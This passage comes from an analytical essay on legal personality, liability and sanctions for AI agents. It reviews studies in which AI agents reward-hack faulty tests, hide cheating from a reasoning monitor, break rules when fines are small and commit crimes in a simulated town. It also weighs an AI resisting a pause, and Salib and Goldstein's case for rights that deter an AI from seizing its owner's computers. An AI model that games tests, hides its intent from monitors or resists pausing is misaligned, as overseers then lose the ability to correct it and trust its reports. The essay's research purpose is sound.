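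They contrast the ship with the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which the local Māori regard as an ancestor. The river became a legal person in 2017, largely so that people would care for it. An ownerless agent could be held liable like a ship without being protected like the river.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, however. Arresting a ship works largely because the owner wants it back and will offer security for its release. An ownerless agent has nobody to do this. Each ship is also unique, whereas copies of an arrested program may still be running elsewhere.

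The agent's money is easier to seize, but a court can seize it without making the agent a legal person. American law already allows lawsuits against things. In *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency* (2006), the defendant was a sum of cash. A court could also order the company that hosts the agent to shut it down. Ship arrest is therefore a good precedent for letting victims claim an agent's assets, but not for giving the agent rights.

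### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Their argument has four main premises:

1. People can't foresee or control everything that capable agents do, so making people liable won't prevent all the harm.
2. Capable agents pursue goals, and they will avoid acts that bring sanctions severe enough to set those goals back.
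3. Almost any goal requires resources, especially computing power.
4. The law can make A-corps the means by which agents hold resources.

If all this is true, agents that run an A-corp have a reason to keep it out of legal trouble, even if they don't care about the law.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital certificate. Its human owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could give other agents limited permissions, such as letting a purchasing agent spend up to $500. Any contract that carried the certificate would bind the A-corp, but no act without it would legally count as the A-corp's.

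This gives each act thin identity, because the certificate links it to the A-corp and its owner. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop through competition. A manager that gives broad permissions to an agent with different goals may lose the A-corp's money. Over time, A-corps that do this should run out of funds, and the remaining ones should behave like single agents with consistent goals. They don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they also propose legal mandates.

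The certificate works well for contracts, since a seller can refuse an order that lacks one. It works less well for wrongdoing, because a manager that wants to break into a rival's network would probably use an agent without a certificate to keep the attack from being traced to the A-corp. To prevent this, every company that rents out computing power would have to refuse agents without certificates.

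The incentive also depends on how much control the human owner keeps. If the owner can withdraw the money or replace the manager at any time, the manager can't count on the resources that are supposed to motivate it. But if the owner can't do either, a manager with harmful goals keeps its funds. Delaware's draft favours the owner, who may withdraw money as long as the company still has enough capital.

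### Rights that make peace worthwhile

Salib and Goldstein, two of the three scholars who proposed the A-corp, go further and propose letting capable future AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for themselves. If such systems had goals that people don't share, both sides would have reason to fear each other, and Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law makes the conflict worse.

Suppose an AI system could gain 50 units of value by seizing its owner's computers. If it has no rights, the owner keeps everything it earns, so it gains nothing from working peacefully. If it has the right to keep 10 units a year, it will gain more from peaceful work than from the seizure after five years. The risk that the seizure fails, which this example leaves out, gives the system a further reason to work peacefully.

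The system needs all three rights. It can't earn anything reliably if its customers may refuse to pay, and it can't save if its owner may take the money. People gain too, because they get the system's work and a trading partner that would lose something by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein also think any further regulation of such systems requires these rights.

The argument depends heavily on the balance of power. If the system could seize 5,000 units instead of 50, 10 a year would no longer be enough. It might also stop needing anything that people sell. The rights would do the most good for a system strong enough to consider fighting but unsure of winning. They would do little for an agent with no lasting goals of its own, which probably describes most agents that would join a computing pool today.

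### The case against personality for AI

Hoel and Aguirre oppose both natural and juristic personality for AI. They argue that natural personality depends on the consciousness of one enduring subject that can feel pleasure and pain. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all because of their architecture. Even if these networks were conscious, they argue, a system that runs as a swarm of instances would not be one enduring subject.

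The claim about architecture is disputed, but swarms raise a problem even for people who reject it. If an agent with rights starts 17 copies, the law must decide whether there are now 18 right-holders. If there are, anyone can create right-holders by copying software. If there is still only one, someone has to determine which of the 18 speaks for it.

Hoel and Aguirre argue against juristic personality on the grounds that giving AI systems almost any rights would lead to more. Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, and an AI system that runs a company can use them all. *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) gives the example of spending money to influence elections. People also sympathise with AI systems more easily than with companies, and the systems can argue for their own rights. If AI systems ever got the vote, they could outnumber human voters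 by copying themselves.

American history gives this argument some support. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's limits on companies' independent political spending. American lawmakers may therefore find it harder to separate rights from one another than Leibo and colleagues suggest, at least if they use the company as the legal form. In a referendum in Newark, Delaware, one property manager voted 31 times through different companies, and the city later changed its rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) also expects AI to gain some legal status eventually, because law proceeds by analogy.

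Companies have been legal persons for centuries and still can't vote in national elections, so legal personality is less likely to lead to further rights than Hoel and Aguirre fear. Hoel also says that rights inherently mean a loss of control, but Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even an AI system with full legal personality could have a mandatory off-switch.

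Another objection is that rights for machines could protect the companies that make and use them from legal responsibility. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) raise it in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, where they compare robot rights to corporate rights, which they say have mainly increased the power of capital over workers, consumers and voters. This objection doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, and it applies directly to Delaware's plan. According to Spotlight Delaware, a supporter described the plan's liability shield as the incentive for companies to take part.

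Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons to control AI systems. They also recommend registering the systems and making their decisions readable in court. One country can't enforce this everywhere, though. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in June 2026, as Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?*

### When the damage exceeds the assets

The A-corp and AI property rights both depend on the threat of losing money. That threat is limited by how much money there is to lose. Suppose a company's only agent handles medical records. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that it does $1 million of damage, and a check that costs $4,000 a year would prevent this. The check is clearly worthwhile for society, because the expected damage is $10,000 a year. Whether it is worthwhile for the company depends on the company's assets:

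| Company's assets | Paid to the victim | Left unpaid | Company's expected yearly loss without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $4,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 | $500 |

If the company has less than $400,000, it saves money by skipping the check. A careful managing agent would also skip it, because doing so protects the company's resources, as Arbel and colleagues expect the agent to do. Competition could make this worse. A company that skips the check has lower costs every year and fails only about once a century, so it may drive out its careful rivals long before it is sued.

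The remedy of requiring each company to hold more capital can fail for AI, because new entities cost almost nothing to create and an owner can divide its activity among many of them. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes this argument in an abstract that appears in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

An owner might have 20 of these agents and $1 million. If one company runs all the agents, the full $1 million is available to the first victim. Checking all 20 costs $80,000 a year, which is less than the owner's expected loss of about $182,000. If the owner instead splits the agents and the money equally among 20 companies, each victim can reach only $50,000. The owner's expected loss falls to $10,000, so the checks would cost more than they could save.

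A minimum capital of $50,000 per company would not prevent this, because all 20 companies meet it. Grouping the agents into four companies of five would not prevent it either, because the expected loss would be about $49,000, still less than the cost of the checks. This agrees with Zucca's conclusion that entities with only a few units each keep most of the liability shield.

Zucca adds a problem that exists even without splitting. Many agents run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail together. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that all 20 agents cause damage at once. The average number of accidents is unchanged, but they now happen together and cost $20 million. A single company with $1 million can pay only 5 percent of that, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year and it won't spend $80,000 on checks.

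Ordinary insurance doesn't easily solve this, because insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents in the same year. A common rule in insurance regulation requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5 percent probability. An insurer could follow this rule and still hold no capital for a shared failure with a yearly chance of 1 in 300, because that is less likely than the 1 in 200 chance the rule uses as its cutoff.

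Developers are often best placed to fix a shared defect, but according to Zucca they bear only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules. They would take enough care only if they bore nearly all the losses that the companies using the model can't pay. If nobody can observe their safety work, they would have to bear all the harm their defects cause. Zucca compares this with securitisation, in which a lender sells loans to investors and must keep at least 5 percent of the risk.

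These problems are serious for the A-corp but don't refute it. Zucca would add up liability across all the entities that one party controls, and would make developers liable for defects and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. A law on A-corps could include both rules, but it would then rely on the human owner and the developer for much of what Arbel and colleagues hoped the AI managers' incentives would achieve.

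Salib and Goldstein's proposal would be harder to fix. An AI system that owned property could transfer most of it to copies of itself before doing something risky, and there would be no human owner to pay for any harm the system could no longer cover. Their argument is stronger when applied to preventing violent conflict, because a system deciding whether to attack stands to lose all its future earnings, not only its current balance.

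Delaware's draft deals with thin funding in a way its sponsors may not have intended. A company must have assets that exceed its debts plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The draft doesn't add up the assets or debts of companies with the same owner, but it requires the owner to pay in more money whenever a company falls short, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. Suppose the clinic wins $1 million from an AIC that has $50,000. Read literally, the draft would make the owner pay the difference, which would largely defeat the liability shield. A court might instead give priority to the clause making the company's debts solely its own.

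### Holding operators and developers liable

The alternative is to leave AI agents without legal personality and hold the people and companies behind them liable. Negligence law covers an operator that gives an agent careless instructions or ignores warnings. Strict liability would go further, because it doesn't require carelessness. For example, the keeper of a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the keeper caged it securely.

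Strict liability partly answers the worry that people can't control capable agents. An operator that must pay for harm regardless of fault has a reason to choose safer models, use fewer agents or keep them away from dangerous tasks, even if it can't foresee a particular decision.

The European Union has moved in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. McCullagh notes that it treats cybersecurity weaknesses as potential defects. However, only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so a patient could claim for an injury, but the other operators in the computing pool could not claim for their lost work.

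Liability law still has a gap for hacked agents. McCullagh explains that if an outsider takes over an agent, the developer or operator is ordinarily liable only if their own conduct contributed to the risk, for example through poor security. The hacker's crime may also break the chain of causation between that conduct and the harm. Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, but this usually requires the defendant to have had exclusive control, which is hard to show after a hack. McCullagh therefore suggests considering strict liability or compulsory insurance.

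Operators can also be too poor to pay. An operator may be a company with $50,000, so splitting is possible even if no agent becomes a legal person. The rules Zucca proposes would be useful here too.

Liability also fails when nobody can identify the operator or the operator is dead. Legal personality would help the victim only if the agent had assets, and a court could probably seize those even if the agent were not a legal person. A compensation fund would be more reliable. In Britain, motor insurers finance a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A levy on registered agents could finance similar compensation for victims of unregistered ones.

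A compensation fund pays victims but doesn't stop the agent from causing more harm. A court can order a hosting company to shut the agent down, but this works only if someone can find every copy. If no one can, and there is no person left to pressure, only the agent's own incentives could prevent further harm. Letting the agent own property might then be useful, if the threat of losing that property changes how the agent behaves.

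## What sanctions can take from an AI agent, and whether agents respond

Besides property, an agent could lose its allowance, its tools or its place in the computing pool. The pool can take these away without any change in the law. Some of these losses prevent violations only if the agent tries to avoid the loss, but others work even if it doesn't.

### Kinds of sanction

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) defines a sanction as a reaction to a violation of a norm, or to compliance with one, whose main aim is to promote compliance. This includes rewards but excludes bad consequences that nobody imposed for that purpose, such as the half unit of its own work that an agent loses to the overload when it overdraws.

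Their typology has six dimensions:

| Dimension | Options | Example in the computing pool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance or enablement | Deducting units punishes an agent; suspending it for ten rounds incapacitates it |
| Issuer | Formal or informal | The scheduler deducts units; other agents refuse to lend any |
| Locus | Self-directed or other-directed | A lender lowers its own trust in a defaulter; a lender demands compensation |
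| Mode | Direct or indirect | The scheduler cuts an agent's allowance; a lender warns other lenders about it |
| Polarity | Positive or negative | An extra unit for a clean record; a deduction |
| Discernability | Noticeable or unnoticeable | A notice of suspension; a lender quietly choosing other borrowers |

A lender that fears retaliation may prefer a sanction that the defaulter doesn't notice. But the defaulter then can't connect the loss to its default, so it has no reason to behave differently.

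The most important dimension of a sanction for AI agents is its purpose. Punishment aims to deter violations by making them less attractive to the agent deciding whether to commit them. Nardin and colleagues separate individual deterrence, which acts on the violator, from general deterrence, which acts on anyone who sees the violator punished. Incapacitation makes a violation impossible for a limited time, whereas regimentation makes it impossible permanently. Incapacitation is a form of containment, so it works whether or not the agent cares about the sanction. Guidance shows the violator how to comply. It may be more useful for agents than for people, because an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute, while retraining people can take months.

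### What an agent can lose

Idowu and colleagues group sanctions against AI agents into penalties on reward or score, restrictions on capability, and restrictions on participation. Money and continued operation deserve separate rows, because they affect the agent and its operator differently:

| Loss | Deterrence of the agent | Containment | Effect through the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Shapes a learning agent, but does nothing to a model that has stopped learning | None until the training succeeds | The developer or operator has to apply it |
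| Money or a deposit | Works if the agent is trying to keep the money | Only if the agent needs money to act | Strong, since the money is usually the operator's |
| Reputation | Works if the agent will need others' trust later | Partial, since others deal with it less | The operator loses business |
| Tools | Works if the agent's task requires them | Strong against harm that requires the tool | The operator gets less work done |
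| Access | Works if the agent's task requires entry | Strong inside the institution, none outside | The operator loses the use of the institution |
| Continued operation | Works if the agent wants to continue or to finish its task | Strong if every copy stops | Weak if the operator can cheaply start another agent |

Penalties on reward can work very well on simple learning agents. A Q-learning agent estimates how much reward each action brings and updates that estimate after every result. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and others in which such agents set prices for competing platforms. Without intervention, the agents learned to keep prices high together. The researchers then changed the learning rule to penalize an agent whenever it priced above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared when it was large.

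A market can't usually do this to its members' agents, because it doesn't control their training. Most agents built on language models also run with fixed parameters, so a penalty doesn't change the model unless the developer retrains it. Training can also teach a model to hide cheating instead of stopping it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating on programming tasks by reading models' written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's findings part of the reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

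Restrictions on capability and participation can work whether or not the agent learns from them. An institution can cut off an agent's communication channels, shared memory or individual tools. It can also exclude the agent in stages. Idowu and colleagues suggest first limiting it to a few partners under closer scrutiny, then removing it for a fixed period, and finally barring it permanently. An agent without access to the pool can't overload it, unless its operator brings it back under another name. Very broad sanctions, though, may also lead agents to give up useful cooperation. If the pool penalised every private arrangement as a possible cartel, agents might stop lending each other units.

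Sanctions that work through the operator rely on deterring people and companies, as ordinary sanctions do. An operator that loses a deposit will remember it, which is another reason to hold the operator responsible by default.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker published the standard account of deterrence in 1968. Suppose a violation brings a gain of *G*, the chance of a sanction is *p*, and the sanction costs the violator *L*. On average, violating the rule leaves the violator better off by *G* − *pL*. The threat therefore removes the incentive if

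*p* × *L* ≥ *G*.

For an operator that gains 5 units by overdrawing and gets caught one time in four, this gives the loss of 20 units worked out earlier. That penalty would not deter an agent that cares only about its own work, because the agent gains 9.5 units by overdrawing and would have to lose 38 when caught.

The chance of a sanction, *p*, is the share of violations that other agents report multiplied by the share of those reports that the pool can prove. If both shares are half, *p* is one in four. Better proof can at most double it, because half of all violations still go unreported.

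The operator also can't lose more than it owns, and it can avoid any penalty larger than the price of a new name by buying one. If a new name costs 15 units, the pool has to catch at least a third of violations for the expected loss to offset a gain of 5 units, however large the official penalty.

All this assumes that the agent knows roughly what *p* and *L* are, because somebody told it or because it remembers earlier cases. It also assumes that the agent can weigh a later loss against an immediate gain and has something to lose that matters to its goals.

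### An agent that keeps no memory

Suppose an operator starts a new agent every round and deletes it afterwards. The agent in round 5 draws 20 units. The pool detects the violation and deducts the penalty from the allowance of the agent in round 6, which has no record of the violation. The penalty therefore doesn't affect the agent that made the decision, and the round 6 agent learns nothing from its smaller allowance.

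Let *s* be the share of the loss that matters to the agent making the decision. The condition becomes

*p* × *s* × *L* ≥ *G*.

If *s* is one half, the pool has to double the penalty. If *s* is zero, no penalty is large enough.

Memory is not necessary, however. The pool could state the penalty at the start of each round. An agent that treats its operator's losses as its own then has a reason to comply, even if the penalty falls on the operator after the agent is gone. For that agent, *s* is 1. The pool could also collect the penalty during the same round, while the agent still needs the units. Neither method works on an agent that cares only about finishing one job and can finish it before the pool collects the penalty.

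Containment works even on an agent that remembers nothing, because a limit of 10 units still restricts it. Charging the operator also avoids the memory problem, because the operator remembers the charge and chooses the next agent's instructions.

### A reputation record as something to lose

An agent's memory may not last, but an institution can keep a lasting record about it. The legal scholar Wulf Kaal argues that such a record gives an agent something to lose, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026). The risk of losing a good record can discourage misconduct. Preserving the record and whatever the agent needs to resume work can also make accepting a temporary pause more attractive than resisting it.

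Suppose an agent's record is worth 100 units to it, and a pause would lose it 5 units by delaying its work. If it resists the pause, it has a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing the record. It should accept, because the average loss from resisting is 50 units, compared with 5 from accepting. But if the pause may last forever, the agent could lose nearly all of the 100 units by accepting, and resisting becomes the better choice. Kaal acknowledges this limit. The argument also requires that enough of what the agent wants can wait.

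Wrongful destruction of records is another limit. It could happen by mistake, or because the person who decides stands to benefit. Suppose misconduct would bring the agent 20 units and cost it the record 30 percent of the time. The expected loss is 30, which is enough to deter. If innocent agents also lose their records 15 percent of the time, misconduct raises the risk by only 15 percentage points, and the expected extra loss falls to 15. In general, if *q* is the chance of a sanction for an agent that complies, the condition is

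(*p* − *q*) × *L* ≥ *G*.

Protecting innocent agents therefore strengthens deterrence, which is why Kaal stresses the question of who can stop a wrongful destruction.

The argument that a record deters agents applies only to those that want something a good record helps them get. A trading agent with a good record may get better terms, but its operator normally keeps the profit. For most current agents, the record probably deters the operator more than the agent.

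### Fines in an agent's instructions

If memory isn't necessary, an agent should respond to a penalty it has only read about. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this on twelve language models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant. They instructed the assistant to watch costs and told it that a state regulation required environmentally certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so a violation saved $2,400. Each request began a new conversation.

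Some prompts mentioned no fine. Others described one of three levels of enforcement:

| Audit | Fine | Chance of a fine needed to offset the saving |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | $2,400 | 100 percent |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | 50 percent |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | 33 percent |

When the prompt worded the regulation as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding a small fine made some of them less compliant. An assistant that only calculated its payoff would violate the rule when no fine was mentioned and comply more as enforcement got stronger. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 percent to 34 percent with the small fine and returned to 100 percent with the large one. Gemma 4, also from Google, fell from 100 percent to 48 percent. Five models stayed at 100 percent.

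The researchers compare this with a 2000 study of day-care centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents apparently treated the fine as a price for lateness. Gemini seems to have obeyed the rule without calculating until the prompt introduced a fine, and when the fine was small, the calculation favoured breaking the rule.

Okamoto and colleagues suggest leaving the penalty amounts out of such models' instructions. That may suit a company instructing its own assistant, but an open institution can't keep its penalties secret from the operators it charges. It would do better to set penalties that satisfy the deterrence condition, or to state the rule as a firm prohibition and block violations where it can.

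Adding to the prompt that another company had received a fine also had a large effect. With the small fine and a less commanding description of the rule, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time without this news and 92 percent with it. Gemini's compliance rose from 12 to 80 percent. This looks like general deterrence, although the news may also have suggested that the rule was serious.

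However, an employee's mention of an urgent deadline easily overrode the threat, reducing every model's rate to 9 percent or less under the same wording and small fine. The size of the fine and its likelihood also rose together, so the study can't separate their effects. Each combination had at most 25 usable answers, so a change from 100 to 93 percent could be chance, but a fall to 34 percent is too large to be.

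In this experiment, the company would have paid the fine. Some of the models evidently treated the company's loss as a reason to comply, which helps an institution that prefers to fine operators.

### Punishment in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studies agents over longer periods in a simulated town, where they live with consequences instead of reading about a fine once. The agents can talk, work, vote, steal and set fire to buildings, using more than 120 tools. Five versions of the town ran for 15 days. Four used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. In the Grok town, all ten agents died within four days. There was a constitution and a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect.

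In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town to see what enforcement would change. The original engine was not public, so they worked from its prompts, profiles and logs. Their smaller version had ten agents and 39 tools, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. Four of the tools were for crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Every agent ran on Grok 4.20 because the Grok town had been the most violent.

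Their first study compared ways of preventing crime over 21 runs. Runs with no enforcement averaged 12.3 crimes. Runs in which every action was signed and recorded, but nothing was done about crimes, averaged 8.7. With only three runs of each, that difference is too small to mean much. In three further runs, software checked each action before it took effect and refused any that were crimes. It refused 87 attempts, and no crimes occurred. One of these three towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

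In some runs the software blocked crimes only partially, allowing a fixed quota of each. It never let the agents exceed a quota, but in one run they used up their quota of intimidation and switched to punching.

The second study added punishment and rewarded crime. An agent that punched or intimidated another gained 80 points of "Influence", which raised its wages. A proven crime led to an immediate sanction. In one version, a random draw decided whether a crime was proven, with odds that matched how often the authorities in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes, for example 49 percent for intimidation. In the other, a signed record proved every true report. But agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few went there. The third study let them report from anywhere.

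These are the totals for five runs of each version:

| Version | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, no enforcement | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Second study, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Second study, signed record | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Second study, blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third study, uncertain proof | 126 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
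| Third study, signed record | 107 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

Anchor was one of the ten agents. Its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentioned physical confrontation. In the third study, it committed 86 percent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime by the same agent, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run. Sanctioned agents also made 32 attacks on agents that had reported them.

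Hyland-Wood and colleagues also checked whether the punishment was large enough and found that agents could still expect to gain from crime, so this result alone doesn't establish that punishment doesn't work on AI agents. An agent gained 80 points from intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. Since victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, the expected loss was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with uncertain proof, both less than the gain. At those reporting rates, the penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points with the signed record and about 500 without it.

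An agent that weighed the penalty against the gain would therefore have reoffended too. Anchor may have been such an agent, or it may have been indifferent to punishment, because losing Influence doesn't matter to an agent whose goal is to start fights. Its written reasoning supports the second explanation, since it treated a report as more of the conflict it was supposed to create.

The results for the other nine agents are harder to interpret. They committed fewer crimes when proof was certain, 11 against 28 in the third study, although they too would have gained from crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had told the agents in the signed-record version that a reported crime "is always proven". That statement may have had more effect than the punishment itself, as news of another company's fine did in the purchasing experiment. The numbers are small, and in one of the five pairs of runs the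 agents committed more crimes when proof was certain.

The zero for blocking is reliable but unsurprising, because the software rejects every attempted punch. Blocking works only on acts that software can recognise, so agents could still insult or mislead one another. The researchers did not measure whether blocking hindered honest agents.

All three authors have a stake in the result. Two of them designed the protocol behind the signed record, which they also tested against a dishonest host, and all three designed the blocking system. They registered their plans in advance and published the code and every run. Bias is a smaller concern than how narrow the test was. It used a single Grok model, and one agent instructed to cause trouble committed most of the crime.

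### Punishment by other agents

In many commons, users give up something of their own to punish one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models that option in a public goods game. Seven agents running on the same model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven share one pot, each contributed token returns only 0.23 to its contributor, so an agent ends the round about 15.4 tokens better off by contributing nothing than by contributing all 20.

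Before contributing, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and one with them. Members of the second group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. In a full group, if the other six agents each spent only one token to punish a free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained by free-riding.

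People in a similar experiment from 2006 used punishment more than reward, and nearly all of them eventually chose the group with sanctions. The models behaved differently:

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
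| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did with hardly any punishment, so the experience of being punished can't explain its cooperation. The possibility of punishment might have helped, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect because the agents chose their own group. OpenAI's o1-mini, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, mostly avoided the group with sanctions and contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions. Sanctions do little to change the least cooperative agents if those agents can opt out of them.

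The researchers ran these models between January and March 2025, so their finding that reasoning models cooperate less may not hold for later models. The game also reshuffled the agents' names each round, which prevented any agent from building a reputation.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared the game with and without a punishment stage, using Qwen 2.5 models from 2024. Adding punishment raises people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more were punished more, so *q* was higher than *p* in the deterrence condition and punishment gave agents a reason to contribute less. The largest model aimed its punishment at low contributors, but it still contributed no more with punishment than without.

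### Cheating that spreads

General deterrence depends on other agents learning about a punishment, which usually means learning about the violation too. Vaid studied what happens when AI agents see another agent cheat. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to work around the tests. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

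Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

One experiment added to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had been penalized. Copying fell from 96 percent to 68 percent, but it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to the penalty, because the reversal and the penalty were added together. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat still copied it.

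A warning from an honest teammate, which is a form of guidance, could reduce cheating more. When the record showed a cheat without marking it as accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But the warning had to come before the record showed the cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment, 82 percent of agents warned after that point still cheated.

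Memory also affected cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, against 32 percent for those that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. An agent without memory can't learn from its punishment, but it also doesn't continue a bad habit, so restarting an agent may sometimes reform it.

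Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Why the results differ

The experiments threatened agents with different losses. The purchasing assistant was told to save money, so a fine in dollars counted directly against its goal. Anchor was told to create conflict, and losing Influence did not prevent that. In Vaid's experiments, agents that copied a cheat faced no stated penalty themselves and knew at most that another agent had received one.

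The agents also learned different things from others' cases. The purchasing assistant could already see how to break the rule, since it only had to pick the cheaper supplier, so it learned from another company's fine only that the rule was enforced. The programming agents had no honest way to pass the faulty test, and the record contained code that passed it. Even a record of a punished violation gave them a method they might not have found alone. An institution that publishes its sanctions should therefore describe the violation in general terms and leave out how it was done.

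The choice of model can matter more than the sanction. With the same small fine and the same firm wording, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B always complied and Gemini 3 Flash complied a third of the time. Model rankings from one task may not carry over to another, as the two results for Claude show. An institution in an open system can't choose its members' models, so it has to expect some agents that obey without a threat, some that weigh the penalty against the gain, and some that don't respond to sanctions at all.

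None of these studies varies the chance and the size of a penalty separately, on both sides of the deterrence condition, for agents with ordinary goals. In *Law in Silico*, a 2025 simulation cited by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, harsher punishments lowered crime, but the agents made single decisions and did not experience the consequences. The simulated market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues comes closer, because its penalties escalate over repeated rounds. The town could provide the missing test with few changes. The penalty for intimidation would rise from 210 points to 500, Anchor would have an ordinary profile, and the simulation would be run again on several models.

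## Scaling sanctions to violations

Most institutions scale their sanctions. They can take into account how serious the violation was, how often the same party has broken the rules, and how certain the proof is. If every violation instead carried the same penalty, set high enough to deter the most tempting one, an agent in the computing pool that drew 11 units because its clock ran slow would lose as much as one that drew 100 on purpose.

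### Seriousness, repetition and proof

The main economic reason to scale sanctions to the seriousness of a violation is marginal deterrence, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1970. Penalties influence both whether people break a rule and how badly they break it, so worse violations need heavier penalties. Stigler pointed out that if a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, the thief may as well steal five thousand.

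If the pool excluded agents for any overdraw, an agent that had decided to take the risk would have no reason to stop at 15 units when it could take 100. If the pool instead charged 2 units for each excess unit and detected half of all overdraws, the agent would lose 1 unit on average for each excess unit and gain only 0.95 from it, so every further unit would leave it worse off.

Repeated violations matter mostly as evidence of intent. Suppose one agent in ten is a cheat that overdraws in half of all rounds, while the others overdraw by mistake in one round in twenty. If a random check catches an agent overdrawing, the chance that it is a cheat is 53 percent. If a second random check catches it again, the chance rises to 92 percent. But this calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. A software fault can make an honest agent overdraw in every round until somebody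 repairs it, which makes its record look worse than a cheat's.

Weak proof is a reason for a milder sanction, because more of the sanctioned agents will be innocent. The pool could scale the penalty to the probability of guilt, so that an agent with a 60 percent chance of being guilty receives 60 percent of the full penalty. But innocent agents would still be punished, and guilty ones would be punished too little. Legal systems more often require stronger proof for harsher sanctions, as when a criminal conviction requires more certainty than an award of damages. The pool could likewise slow an agent down for one round based on a plausible report, and exclude it only if a signed record shows what it drew.

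### Reasons to start mild

Wrongful findings add up quickly. Suppose the pool checks each agent 50 times a month, and 2 percent of checks on honest agents wrongly report an overdraw. If the pool expels agents after one report, it will lose about 64 percent of its honest agents in a month. If it waits for the fourth report, it will lose about 2 percent. But over ten months, an honest agent will receive ten false reports on average, and nearly all honest agents will reach the fourth. A sanctions ladder that counts reports therefore has to let old ones lapse.

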